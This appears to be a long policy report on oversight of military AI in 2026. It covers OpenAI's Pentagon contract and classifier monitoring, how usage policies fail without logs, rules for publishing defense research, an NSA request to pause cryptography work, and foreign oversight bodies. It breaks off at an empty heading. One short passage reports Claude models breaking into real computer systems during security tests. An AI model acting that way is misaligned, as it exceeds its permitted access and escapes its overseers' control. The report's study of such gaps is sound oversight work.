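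OpenAI says it has kept more of those abilities. It reached a deal for classified networks on the day Hegseth's deadline expired and then published some of the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes," with some limits.

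The limit on weapons is narrower than the red line. The contract says the Pentagon will not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control." The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not mean that a human must approve each target, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so the clause may rule out very little.

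OpenAI relies more on delivering its model only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Cloud-only delivery would prevent a drone that has lost its radio link from using the model, but a drone that stays connected could in principle take instructions from a distant data center. The restriction also does not stop a person from using the model in Maven to draw up a list of targets.

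On March 2 OpenAI announced added language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." The limit also covers personal data the government buys from companies. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. The word "intentionally" leaves some room for Americans' data that analysts collect while looking for someone else. OpenAI also says that later changes in law or policy cannot loosen the limits. However, the weapons directive is the only rule that the published text ties to a dated version.

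OpenAI monitors the model with its own safety software and can update its classifiers. It says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Engineers with clearances will work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop." In its statement, OpenAI does not explain whether these employees may read prompts, how many they can review, or what they may tell colleagues without clearances. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, the remedy OpenAI names is to end the contract.

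Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, according to the California court's summary of a press report. He runs a competitor that had just lost the business, so he is not a neutral source. OpenAI should still be able to see more than Anthropic did if it really can run its classifiers and read the results, which nobody outside has been able to check.

Much less is known about the other two. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, says that Google's April agreement lets the military use its Gemini model for lawful purposes on classified work, but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It adds that the detailed terms were unpublished. If the summary is accurate, Google obtained written exclusions much like the ones Anthropic wanted, but their exact wording could make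 them as narrow as OpenAI's.

On May 1 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). In June a Google director resigned over the company's military contracts, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). In October the departures of two researchers drew further attention to Google's oversight of this work.

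xAI also agreed to put Grok on classified systems, according to Angelo (2026), in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, but does not appear to have published its terms. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so xAI's contract probably contains it. The Intercept had to sue for records of the four companies' dealings with the Pentagon, which Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described in September.

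### Can a usage policy work without logs?

The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab school strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. His uncertainty fits the court record, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. The company also could not have established whether the strike had broken its usage policy.

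To enforce a policy, a company must notice a violation, find out who was responsible and act on it. Without logs, it usually won't notice the violation. For example, an agency that wanted profiles of 10,000 Americans could ask for them one at a time, and each request might look like an ordinary background check. The model could answer every one without detecting mass surveillance, because the pattern appears only when someone compares the requests.

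The ban on autonomous warfare has a similar weakness. A list of coordinates is the same text whether an officer will check it or another program will send it straight to a drone, so neither the model nor a classifier that processes only prompts and replies could detect the difference. The company would need to know how the integrator had connected the model to other systems.

Asking people is a partial substitute for logs. The Anthropic executive did this after the Maduro operation, and Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust the company, so other suppliers now have less reason to ask. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage open debate among the people who best understand how the technology might go wrong.

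A written restriction can still have some effect. Pentagon lawyers may tell officers to obey it, and an employee who saw a violation could report a specific breach. But without logs or another source of information, a usage policy depends on the customer's honesty. A developer can credibly claim to enforce its policy only if its staff, or someone independent of the users, can see how the users employ the model.

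### What a safety team loses

After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic could study their actions step by step. If a model behaved like this on a classified network, the company's researchers might never hear of it, because someone at the Pentagon would first have to notice, save the records and decide that the company had a need to know.

The researchers would also miss failures that their own tests do not produce. A company can invent military prompts, but it cannot easily imitate a flood of intercepted messages, half of them mistranslated, during a real attack. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. Officers may well have been satisfied, but their feedback is weak evidence of how often Claude was wrong,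 because an officer who does not notice a wrong answer will not complain about it.

Classification slows corrections to both the public and classified versions of a model. If Anthropic finds a flaw in the public version, an older copy on a classified network keeps the flaw until the government approves a replacement. If the Pentagon finds the flaw first and classifies it, hospitals and programmers may keep using a public version with the same flaw.

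Safety researchers with clearances can reduce this loss. If one of them sees a model invent a source for an intelligence report, they cannot take the report back to the office, but they could try to reproduce the error with made-up, unclassified documents and, if officials agree, share those with colleagues. This should work for general faults such as invented sources or overconfidence, but it will be harder when the failure depends on what a secret sensor recorded.

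Training a model on classified data, which would have to happen in secure data centers, would further limit what its developer can see. Officials could classify the trained model as well as the data. The developer's researchers without security clearances, who may include most of its experts on why models misbehave, could then study neither the prompts nor the model.

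## How much defense-funded AI research can be published?

People who cannot study a classified AI model can often study similar models openly, sometimes with Pentagon funding. Much of what the public knows about how image classifiers fail comes from university research of this kind. A 1985 presidential directive protects this research, but the protection weakens as a project gets closer to a system the military uses.

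### National Security Decision Directive 189

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American science. In 1982 the Pentagon forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific exchange.

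President Reagan's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, calls for the results of federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and it excludes product design and proprietary research. If an agency thinks national security requires control, it must classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. It may not impose other restrictions unless a statute provides for them.

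Classification rules limit what officials can keep secret. For example, officials may not classify information to hide embarrassing failures. The Obama administration's order also forbids them to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

Scientists mostly welcomed the directive. The Physics Today article *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called it a milestone, while *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memo. The exception for statutes has proved important because it leaves room for export controls.

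In a 2010 memo, Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of purchasing, promised not to restrict unclassified fundamental research unless laws or regulations required it, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The memo counts applied research on a university campus as fundamental, except in rare cases where it is likely to disclose the performance of a military system. That exception matters for AI because an error rate is a measure of performance.

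### How a project loses the exemption

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign student in the United States can count as exporting it, so a laboratory might need a license before that student could join a project, unless an exemption applied.

The Commerce Department's rules exempt technology and software that come out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The State Department's rules on weapons technology have a narrower research exemption that covers only accredited American universities, so a company laboratory cannot use it (Code of Federal Regulations, *Public domain*, 2022).

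A project can lose these protections in several ways:

- The sponsor gains the power to block publication. Sponsors may briefly check a paper for patentable ideas or their own proprietary data. But Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns that a general requirement to hold a paper "pending review" ends the exemption.
- The sponsor limits which nationalities may take part. An informal promise can be enough, according to UT Martin's *licenses and exclusions*, even if the contract does not mention it.
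- The work uses controlled unclassified information (CUI), which agencies may restrict although it is not classified.
- The team moves from general research to applied work on a particular military system, and accepts controls on the results.

The exemption also covers only the results of the research. The University of California tells its staff that they may still need a license if a project gives them access to export-controlled technology or military equipment.

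Defense contracts can add a stricter rule. DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause, bars contractors from releasing any unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's approval. The main exceptions are information that is already public and projects that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. Such projects cannot involve "covered defense information," a category that includes much of the CUI the Pentagon supplies to contractors. The clause also applies to subcontractors, so a university working for a defense company may have to send its request for approval through that company.

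A restricted result can still become public later. Once the agency approves its unlimited release or the publication restrictions expire, export controls can generally stop applying to the research too.

### Distribution statements

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) makes the Defense Technical Information Center responsible for collecting the department's scientific and technical reports. Each report should be marked with a letter that shows who may read it.

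| Statement | Who may read the report |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | U.S. government agencies |
| C | U.S. government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Defense Department and its American contractors |
| E | The Defense Department only |
| F | Only people whom the responsible office approves |

An unclassified report can carry any of these letters, which are not classification levels. Fundamental research should normally get an A. For the other letters, officials must choose a reason from a list, which includes protecting critical technology, protecting information about vulnerabilities, and avoiding the release of test results that might give a product's manufacturer an unfair advantage or disadvantage. An official could therefore limit a report's distribution partly because it makes a supplier's classifier look bad, if the official thinks the comparison is unfair.

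### One camouflage experiment under three sets of rules

Suppose a university team finds that an image classifier recognizes 90 percent of trucks in the open but only 40 percent under a certain camouflage pattern.

If the team has a basic research grant with no publication limits and uses public photographs, it can publish everything, including both figures, the pattern, the code and the trained model. Foreign students can also take part. An enemy can read the paper too, but will learn about a weakness in a university's classifier that the military's may not share.

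If the Pentagon supplies drone images marked CUI under a contract with the standard clause, the team may publish only what the contracting officer approves. The officer would probably allow a description of the method and any results from public photographs, and might allow a general statement that camouflage sharply reduced accuracy. The images would stay restricted, and the trained model probably would too, since it might reveal them. The officer could approve or withhold the exact figures. The clause sets no standard for the officer's decisions, so the officer can refuse without finding that publication would damage national security. Directive 189 was meant to prevent this kind of informal control, but it does not protect a project that is no longer fundamental research.

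If the team tests a system that troops are using, the figures show how vulnerable that system is, and a classification guide will probably make them Secret. The researchers would need clearances, and their report would go to the program office. With approval, they might publish the testing method or general advice, such as including camouflaged vehicles in every test. They could not publish either percentage or the pattern's effect on that system.

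The public therefore learns most about the classifier with the least military importance. A team can reduce this problem by first running the experiment on public photographs, under a separate grant, and publishing the results before accepting restricted data. Military testers can then try the same pattern on their own software.

### Which defense AI programs publish?

DARPA has published a great deal about fooling image classifiers. Its GARD program, which studied defenses against deliberate deception, publicly released testing software and more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to confuse object detectors. In 2018 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's innovation unit released xView, a set of satellite images with about a million labeled objects. The geospatial agency later took over much of Project Maven, whose error rates remain secret.

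Programs tend to publish less when they move from simulations to real equipment. In 2020 DARPA livestreamed a simulated dogfight in which an AI pilot beat a human 5–0. In 2023 an AI flew a modified F-16 against a human pilot in another F-16. Officials announced the flights as a success the following year but declined to say who had won, citing national security. The score could have helped an enemy estimate the software's skill, but the public could not judge how well the AI had performed without it.

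Some failures do become public. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, said in a talk that an experimental target-recognition model had performed well on images like those it was trained on. When the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed, it was right about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence suggested 90 percent. Outsiders still have no test report to check the result against.

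Nobody appears to have counted whether defense AI programs publish failures less often than successes. In medicine, the difference can be large. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published literature with 74 antidepressant trials registered with American regulators. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished, published 11 as if they had succeeded, and published only 3 with results that matched the regulators' judgment.

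University AI research may have less of this bias, because finding a way to fool a famous model can greatly advance a researcher's career, while a program manager has less to gain when their own model fails. The Defense Technical Information Center could settle the question without releasing any restricted reports by counting how many successful and failed AI tests received each distribution statement.

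### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

The newest dispute concerns research that AI companies fund themselves. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

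Their statement did not announce a pause, though two days earlier The New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that both companies and Google had complied. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less certain that every company complied. He also reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

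According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and to get a first look at significant findings. One source warned that foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it. Reuters could not establish whether the government intended to make these proposals binding.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, had published a column on December 4 titled *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). The companies cited it in their statement, although it does not mention the NSA's request. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure while engineers prepare a fix, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and a discovery made in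 one country may soon be made in another. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this argument does not depend on that interest.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a different view on a podcast. He said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and "who sees what when."

Directive 189 covers only federally funded research, so it does not settle this dispute. Officials also cannot normally classify research that a company does on its own, which may explain why the NSA made a request instead of issuing an order. They would have a much stronger basis for classifying the work if the companies did it under a government contract.

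### Earlier fights over cryptography

In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that papers at its upcoming conference might break arms-export rules. MIT temporarily stopped mailing the paper on RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the internet. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it after protests.

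The two sides reached a compromise in 1981. A group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes but could not insist on them. Many researchers took part, though Davida opposed the plan.

Conflict returned in the 1990s over export limits on encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his code. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, and the government loosened its rules before the full court could rehear the case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What technologies are considered "fundamental research"?* still excludes encryption code from the usual exemption for published information.

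Secrecy has a mixed record of keeping discoveries from outside researchers. A British government mathematician found a method equivalent to RSA encryption in 1973, and academics rediscovered it within four years. But IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, secret from 1974 until Israeli researchers published it in 1990.

AI has probably shortened the time that such secrets last. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. That gap is only a rough guide to how long a secret would last, because a rival with an equally good model might not look for the same weakness. Still, keeping a method secret for a few months could give companies time to replace vulnerable systems. A long halt to research is harder to justify, because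 it would also keep American researchers from finding the next weakness.

### Does the 1985 rule still fit AI?

The JASON scientists studied research security in 2019 and recommended keeping the directive's principles. They also advised against using CUI to create a middle level of restriction around fundamental research. A clear rule lets a university determine before a project starts whether foreign students can join and whether they can publish their dissertations. The military also benefits, because its classifiers often rely on methods that academics have tested in public.

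Critics can point out that turning a physics paper into a weapon in 1985 usually took years of engineering, whereas an army today can download a published model and adapt it in weeks. Publication can also add to a set of harmless facts that together reveal a secret. Classification is too broad a restriction for a result that is only slightly risky, because it shuts out most of the university.

AI research can move quickly from publication to use in weapons, which is a good reason to review some projects more carefully before funding them. The case for abandoning the directive is weaker, because it already lets agencies classify dangerous results. The larger problem is that much of the most advanced AI research now happens in companies without federal grants, where the directive doesn't protect researchers or give agencies a procedure to follow.

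For universities, the main changes of 2026 concern CUI. In June, the officials who write federal purchasing rules proposed a definition of it that would exclude university research covered by Directive 189, according to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026). EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for technology in higher education, welcomed parts of the proposal but asked for clearer wording. In July, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification program for contractors, due in November. A Department of War (2026) memo lets program offices accept self-assessments, though contractors must still meet the basic security standard.

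These changes could spare a university from treating its own fundamental research as CUI and make the military's data cheaper to handle. They probably would not help the camouflage team publish its results from restricted drone images, because the images would keep their markings and the contracting officer would still have to approve the paper.

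## Do overseers in other countries see more?

Researchers outside the military can study open models, but only overseers with access can examine the systems troops use. In some democracies, these overseers have stronger legal rights than overseers in the United States. Canadian reviewers can demand almost any national security file, and opposition members of the German parliament can force an inquiry into a military operation. Yet no government appears to have published how often one of its targeting systems is wrong.

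| Country | Who may examine secret military work | What they may demand | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The Intelligence and Security Committee, for intelligence; the Defence Committee, for most of the armed forces | The first may see secret papers unless a minister refuses; the second depends on what the government agrees to share | The Prime Minister can cut the first committee's reports |
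| Israel | The State Comptroller, who audits the government; closed subcommittees of the parliament, the Knesset | The comptroller can demand documents from the army | A Knesset subcommittee can withhold security audits |
| Netherlands | A review committee for the intelligence services; special commissions of inquiry | The services' files; for a commission, officials' cooperation | Ministers declassify secret passages |
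| Canada | The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Any national security or intelligence file except cabinet secrets | NSIRA, after consulting the department |
| Australia | One inspector-general for intelligence and another for the armed forces | Both can compel documents and testimony | Ministers and defense chiefs |
| Germany | The parliament's defense committee | Files and witnesses, when it sits as a committee of inquiry | The committee, except for classified material |

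### Britain's two committees

In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State, in Syria. The Intelligence and Security Committee could read the intelligence about the threat Khan posed. But the government treated the strike itself as a military matter outside the committee's remit, and withheld the main paper officials sent to ministers. The committee complained about this in its 2017 report.

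The Defence Committee can ask about military operations but has no firm right to see the intelligence behind them. If a model recommended a target based on intercepted messages and an officer then ordered an attack, neither committee could be sure of being able to trace the whole process from the messages to the attack.

Neither committee routinely oversees the special forces, and governments of both main parties have refused to comment on their operations. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, officials can withhold anything that relates to these forces, however strong the public interest in releasing it. For other defense information, they must weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest. The government can make exceptions, as it did in 2022 when it set up a judge-led inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by special forces in Afghanistan, though the inquiry has taken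 much of its evidence in private.

A committee of the House of Lords, the UK Parliament's unelected upper chamber, spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee concluded that the Ministry of Defence's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had not "lived up to reality," and said it had not yet found the openness the ministry claimed. It also wrote that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability," as Computer Weekly reported, because Parliament already has ways to handle sensitive information. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), also from Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, describes the committee's members as coming entirely from the political and security establishment.

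The House of Lords committee's report on AI in weapon systems contained 36 conclusions and recommendations. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), the UK Government declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published its main rulebook on AI, which it had begun writing before the committee reported. The British public can now read the rules, but neither the Lords nor the ministry has published test results for a system in service.

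### Israel's censor, comptroller and courts

Israeli journalists must submit articles on sensitive security subjects to a military censor. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the censor may block an article only if publication would almost certainly cause real harm to security. According to +972 Magazine, the censor blocked 1,635 articles in 2024 and cut parts of 6,265 others. The magazine's reports on Lavender and the Gospel appeared under this system, so the censor does not block every embarrassing story.

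Israel's State Comptroller can audit the army, but a Knesset subcommittee may keep the results secret. In one audit, the comptroller examined how the army and the defense ministry worked together on certain activities, and inspected government defense companies (State Comptroller of Israel, 2025). The subcommittee published only parts of the report. One of its headings is "Policy Regarding a Specific Area," and readers cannot tell whether the area is AI.

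The comptroller's two known public audits of AI are about other matters. The first, from November 2024, examined national preparedness. The second, which The Jerusalem Post covered in 2026, warned that government bodies were adopting AI too slowly.

The comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, is willing to criticize the defense establishment. A harsh 2026 audit described how Israel lost weapons production lines over two decades, according to Ynet's *Israel's arms production failures endangered troops, report says*. Englman withheld another audit, of the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, on security grounds. He has also fought the army over investigating its failure on October 7, 2023. He claimed full authority to investigate, while the army argued that his methods denied it due process, according to Globes' *State Comptroller slams gov't for war failings on civilian matters* (2025). The Jerusalem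 Post later reported that court proceedings had stalled the wider investigations.

Israeli courts can hear challenges to military operations that American courts would probably refuse. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army needs solid information before it kills a suspected militant, and that an independent investigation must follow. Judges can also read secret evidence in private. A court applying that ruling to Lavender could ask whether 20 seconds of checking produces solid information, but none appears to have done so in public. The Knesset's defense subcommittees meet behind closed doors, so outsiders don't know whether members have asked the same question.

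### The Dutch inquiry into the Hawija strike

On the night of June 2, 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. A large store of explosives blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. One lawmaker put the number at 85 in a 2026 debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The public did not learn that Dutch pilots had carried out the attack until October 2019, when the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS reported it.

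Nothing on the public record suggests that AI chose this target. But the case shows that an ally may learn little about a target American officers selected, and the same could happen with a target from Maven.

The Americans shared the underlying intelligence only within the Five Eyes, their alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands had an officer at the air command center in Qatar who could refuse any strike that broke Dutch rules or the laws of war. This "red card holder" had neither an intelligence analyst nor a lawyer on hand. In October 2014 a Dutch officer there wrote that he had to trust the American estimates of civilian harm because he was not allowed to see them, according to an addendum by the official inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026).

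Dutch military intelligence warned the country's top commander about this problem that month. It estimated that a better system would need dozens more staff, several million euros and nine months to a year. Its analysts did not join the targeting work in Qatar until May 2016, almost a year after the strike.

Parliament voted unanimously for an inquiry in May 2020, and the government appointed a commission that November. Its members needed clearances and a secure office, which took until the following spring. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) reports that it spent more than a year arranging to talk to officials at the Pentagon and CENTCOM. CENTCOM's targeting experts answered questions by video, but the command canceled a planned visit at the last moment.

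Reporters had more success with American records, and obtained more of the main American investigation than the Pentagon had first given the Dutch ministry. Dutch pilots had dropped the bombs, but in January 2016 the ministry received only a partly redacted summary. NRC and NOS requested the investigation under FOIA, and in April 2020 they obtained a longer summary and 24 attachments, also with redactions. The U.S. Army said in its cover letter that it was still withholding details of intelligence sources and methods, among other things.

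The commission also had trouble getting information from the Dutch government. Dutch military intelligence refused one of its requests, saying it had already answered every question. The defense ministry said that video from a Dutch flight the morning after the strike had been recorded over because it showed nothing relevant. In March 2025, two months after the commission published its report, the ministry found the video at an air base. It showed that the explosion had flattened the industrial area and destroyed part of a residential district beside it. Archive staff had made the recordings searchable the previous September, while the inquiry was still running, but nobody told the commission.

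The commission reopened its inquiry and concluded that the ministry had unacceptably hindered parliament's oversight. A separate inquiry found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden the video. It blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organization, and noted that American drone pictures had shown the damage better, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). Both conclusions can be true, because a badly kept archive can obstruct an inquiry without anyone intending it.

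American secrecy probably did the most harm before the strike, because a Dutch officer who knew more might have refused it. Afterwards, disorder within the ministry delayed the inquiry at least as much as the Pentagon did.

The ministry has since agreed to tell parliament within a week when it opens an internal investigation into suspected civilian casualties. It also now reviews what it can release before, during and after each mission. In 2026 the defense minister sent parliament an internal report on a Dutch strike in Mosul ten years earlier (Tweede Kamer's *Completion of internal investigation into the use of force in Mosul, Iraq*). The ministry also plans to seek written understandings with its usual partners about reporting civilian casualties, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). To cover AI, such an understanding would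 also have to ensure that the Dutch officer knows whether software proposed the target and how old its data were.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) says its mandate lets it review the national security or intelligence activities of any federal department, including National Defence. It could therefore examine software that military analysts use to sort intercepted messages. It is less clear whether NSIRA could examine a combat unit's target list, because an ordinary military operation may not count as a national security or intelligence activity.

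Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has begun a review of AI across the country's security agencies, and it sent copies of the letter announcing the review to the country's top general and the senior official at National Defence (NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Reviewers may ask for documents, interviews and access to the systems. They may also carry out "independent inspections of some technical systems," according to the letter as quoted by the radio station CJME. If they test a military model and publish even a rough result, they will tell the public more than any other body described here has. NSIRA does not appear to have published any findings yet.

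An overseer may also have to fight to publish its findings. In 2023 Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) completed a review that found some of the military's work with human intelligence sources might break the law. When NSIRA decided to release a redacted version, the defense department and the armed forces asked a court to block the release unless NSIRA removed more (Nardi (2025), in *Armed Forces, DND suing watchdog to block publication of critical report*). They could try to keep NSIRA's conclusions from the public without disputing its right to read the files.

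Australia divides oversight between two inspectors-general. The inspector-general for intelligence can enter offices and question staff under oath. That authority covers the defense agencies that intercept signals and analyze satellite images, but not the forces that act on their reports, which fall under the inspector-general for the armed forces.

The second office ran Australia's best-known military inquiry, which lasted four years and had the power to compel soldiers to testify. In 2020 the government published a redacted version of the report, which described credible information that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. The inquiry shows that a military inspector can expose serious wrongdoing. But after a mistaken strike involving AI, the evidence might be split between the two offices, as it might between Britain's two committees.

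### Germany's minority right

In September 2009 a German colonel in Kunduz, Afghanistan, called in American jets to bomb two fuel trucks that the Taliban had hijacked. The bombs killed about 100 people, many of them civilians. That November the tabloid Bild published details that the defense ministry had not disclosed, and the minister responsible resigned.

Under the German constitution, the parliament's defense committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, and must do so if a quarter of its members ask. In an inquiry that began in December 2009, the committee questioned many witnesses in closed session, but in 2011 it published a long report containing the conflicting conclusions of the government and opposition parties. In the U.S. Congress, a minority usually cannot issue a subpoena. A German opposition party with enough seats could demand the records of a failed AI-assisted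 strike even if the governing parties preferred to wait until after an election.

### What outsiders can learn about China and Russia

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party and answer to its Central Military Commission, which also controls their inspectors and auditors. The national legislature approves the defense budget but does not investigate weapons independently. Russia's parliament has a defense committee, but much of the military budget is secret. Since 2022 Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities call false information about the armed forces.

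Foreign researchers have nevertheless learned a good deal about Chinese military AI from public records. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University studied 343 AI contracts that Chinese military units and state defense companies had awarded in 2020. They could see what the buyers wanted, such as software for intelligence analysis or autonomous vehicles. They also identified 273 suppliers, only 8 percent of which were on American sanctions or export-control lists.

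Chinese military journals are franker than state media, which mostly advertise success. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick, also of Georgetown, read 59 articles by Chinese defense experts, who worried about poor data, weak communications networks and inadequate testing. Outsiders can learn from these articles which problems trouble Chinese specialists, but not whether a particular system has them. The most secret contracts never appear in public databases, and an author may be describing a laboratory project that no military unit uses.

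The best evidence about Russian military AI often comes from the battlefield. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding American-designed Nvidia processors in captured Russian drones that appeared to use AI to find targets. Engineers can learn a lot from captured drones, including things that no Russian overseer would be allowed to publish.

### Military gaps in international law

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. If a company sells the same image-recognition model to farmers and to an army, the act can still cover the civilian product, but it gives nobody a right to see how the military version performs. EU governments justify the exemption partly by citing the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state.

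The Council of Europe, a separate organization with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defense completely. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

An older treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, does cover weapons. Article 36 of the protocol, which was adopted in 1977, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Germany, China and Russia have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, though the Pentagon conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

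Article 36 does not require a state to publish a review, or even to announce that one took place. It also does not specify whether software that recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare." A government could decide that it does not and skip the review without outsiders knowing. States could disclose more without revealing how a weapon works. For example, they could publish the date of each review, the type of system, and whether lawyers looked at it again after a major software update.

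### Has wider access told the public more about AI?

The Dutch, German and Australian inquiries made public a great deal about particular killings, but none measured the accuracy of an AI system. The British inquiry examined AI but dealt mainly with policy. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from the Israeli officers who talked to a reporter, even though Israel's comptroller has broad rights to documents.

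One reason is that investigators in Hawija and Kunduz already knew which strike to ask about, and the press had helped force both inquiries. Even a reviewer with the right to see every file may find no record of whether software helped choose the target, as in al-Rawi's case.

Canada's review could break this pattern because NSIRA chose AI as the subject without waiting for a scandal.

### Does openness put democracies at a disadvantage?

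Chinese and Russian officers can read what democratic governments publish, while their own governments release much less. Marijan (2025) warns in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that too much detail about how a system works could help someone poison its data or interfere with it. China's behavior suggests that even routine records can be valuable. In 2023 Chinese databases restricted foreign users' access, and The Wall Street Journal reported that what American think tanks were finding in them had alarmed Chinese officials.

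In the war against the Islamic State, Canada published information about its airstrikes while the Netherlands said very little about its own, although both belonged to the same coalition. In 2019 the Dutch defense minister said that coalition members had agreed to put the safety of everyone, including pilots, first. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija found no joint agreement on what to disclose, and each country had made its own choice. Nobody appears to have shown that Canada's openness endangered its pilots. The comparison is limited, because the Islamic State had no air force and few ways to exploit such information, whereas China could do much more with a model's error rates.

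Secrecy can also weaken an authoritarian government's own military. In 2024 Bloomberg cited American intelligence assessments that corruption in China's Rocket Force had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If that is true, the lack of outside scrutiny helped hide a serious weakness from China's own commanders.

The claim of a disadvantage is therefore strongest for details such as the conditions in which a model fails, and weak for the date of a legal review or whether software proposed a target in a strike years ago. The Netherlands kept its part in the Hawija strike secret for four years. Its F-16s had already come home by the time of the 2019 reports, but the ministry still hesitated to confirm that they had been there.

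## Could reviewers with clearances examine these systems and report in public?

Canada's review agency can inspect AI systems inside secret agencies and publish what it finds. No American body outside the Pentagon appears to have inspected a targeting system and published its findings. Marijan considers an audit by a reputable third party the ideal, but expects armed forces to audit their own systems. Her more modest goal is "translucency," a partial view of the uses that matter most for global security.

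Reviewers need access to classified information, which only the government can grant or revoke. Reviewers who want to keep working therefore have a reason not to offend the government.

### Five tests of independence

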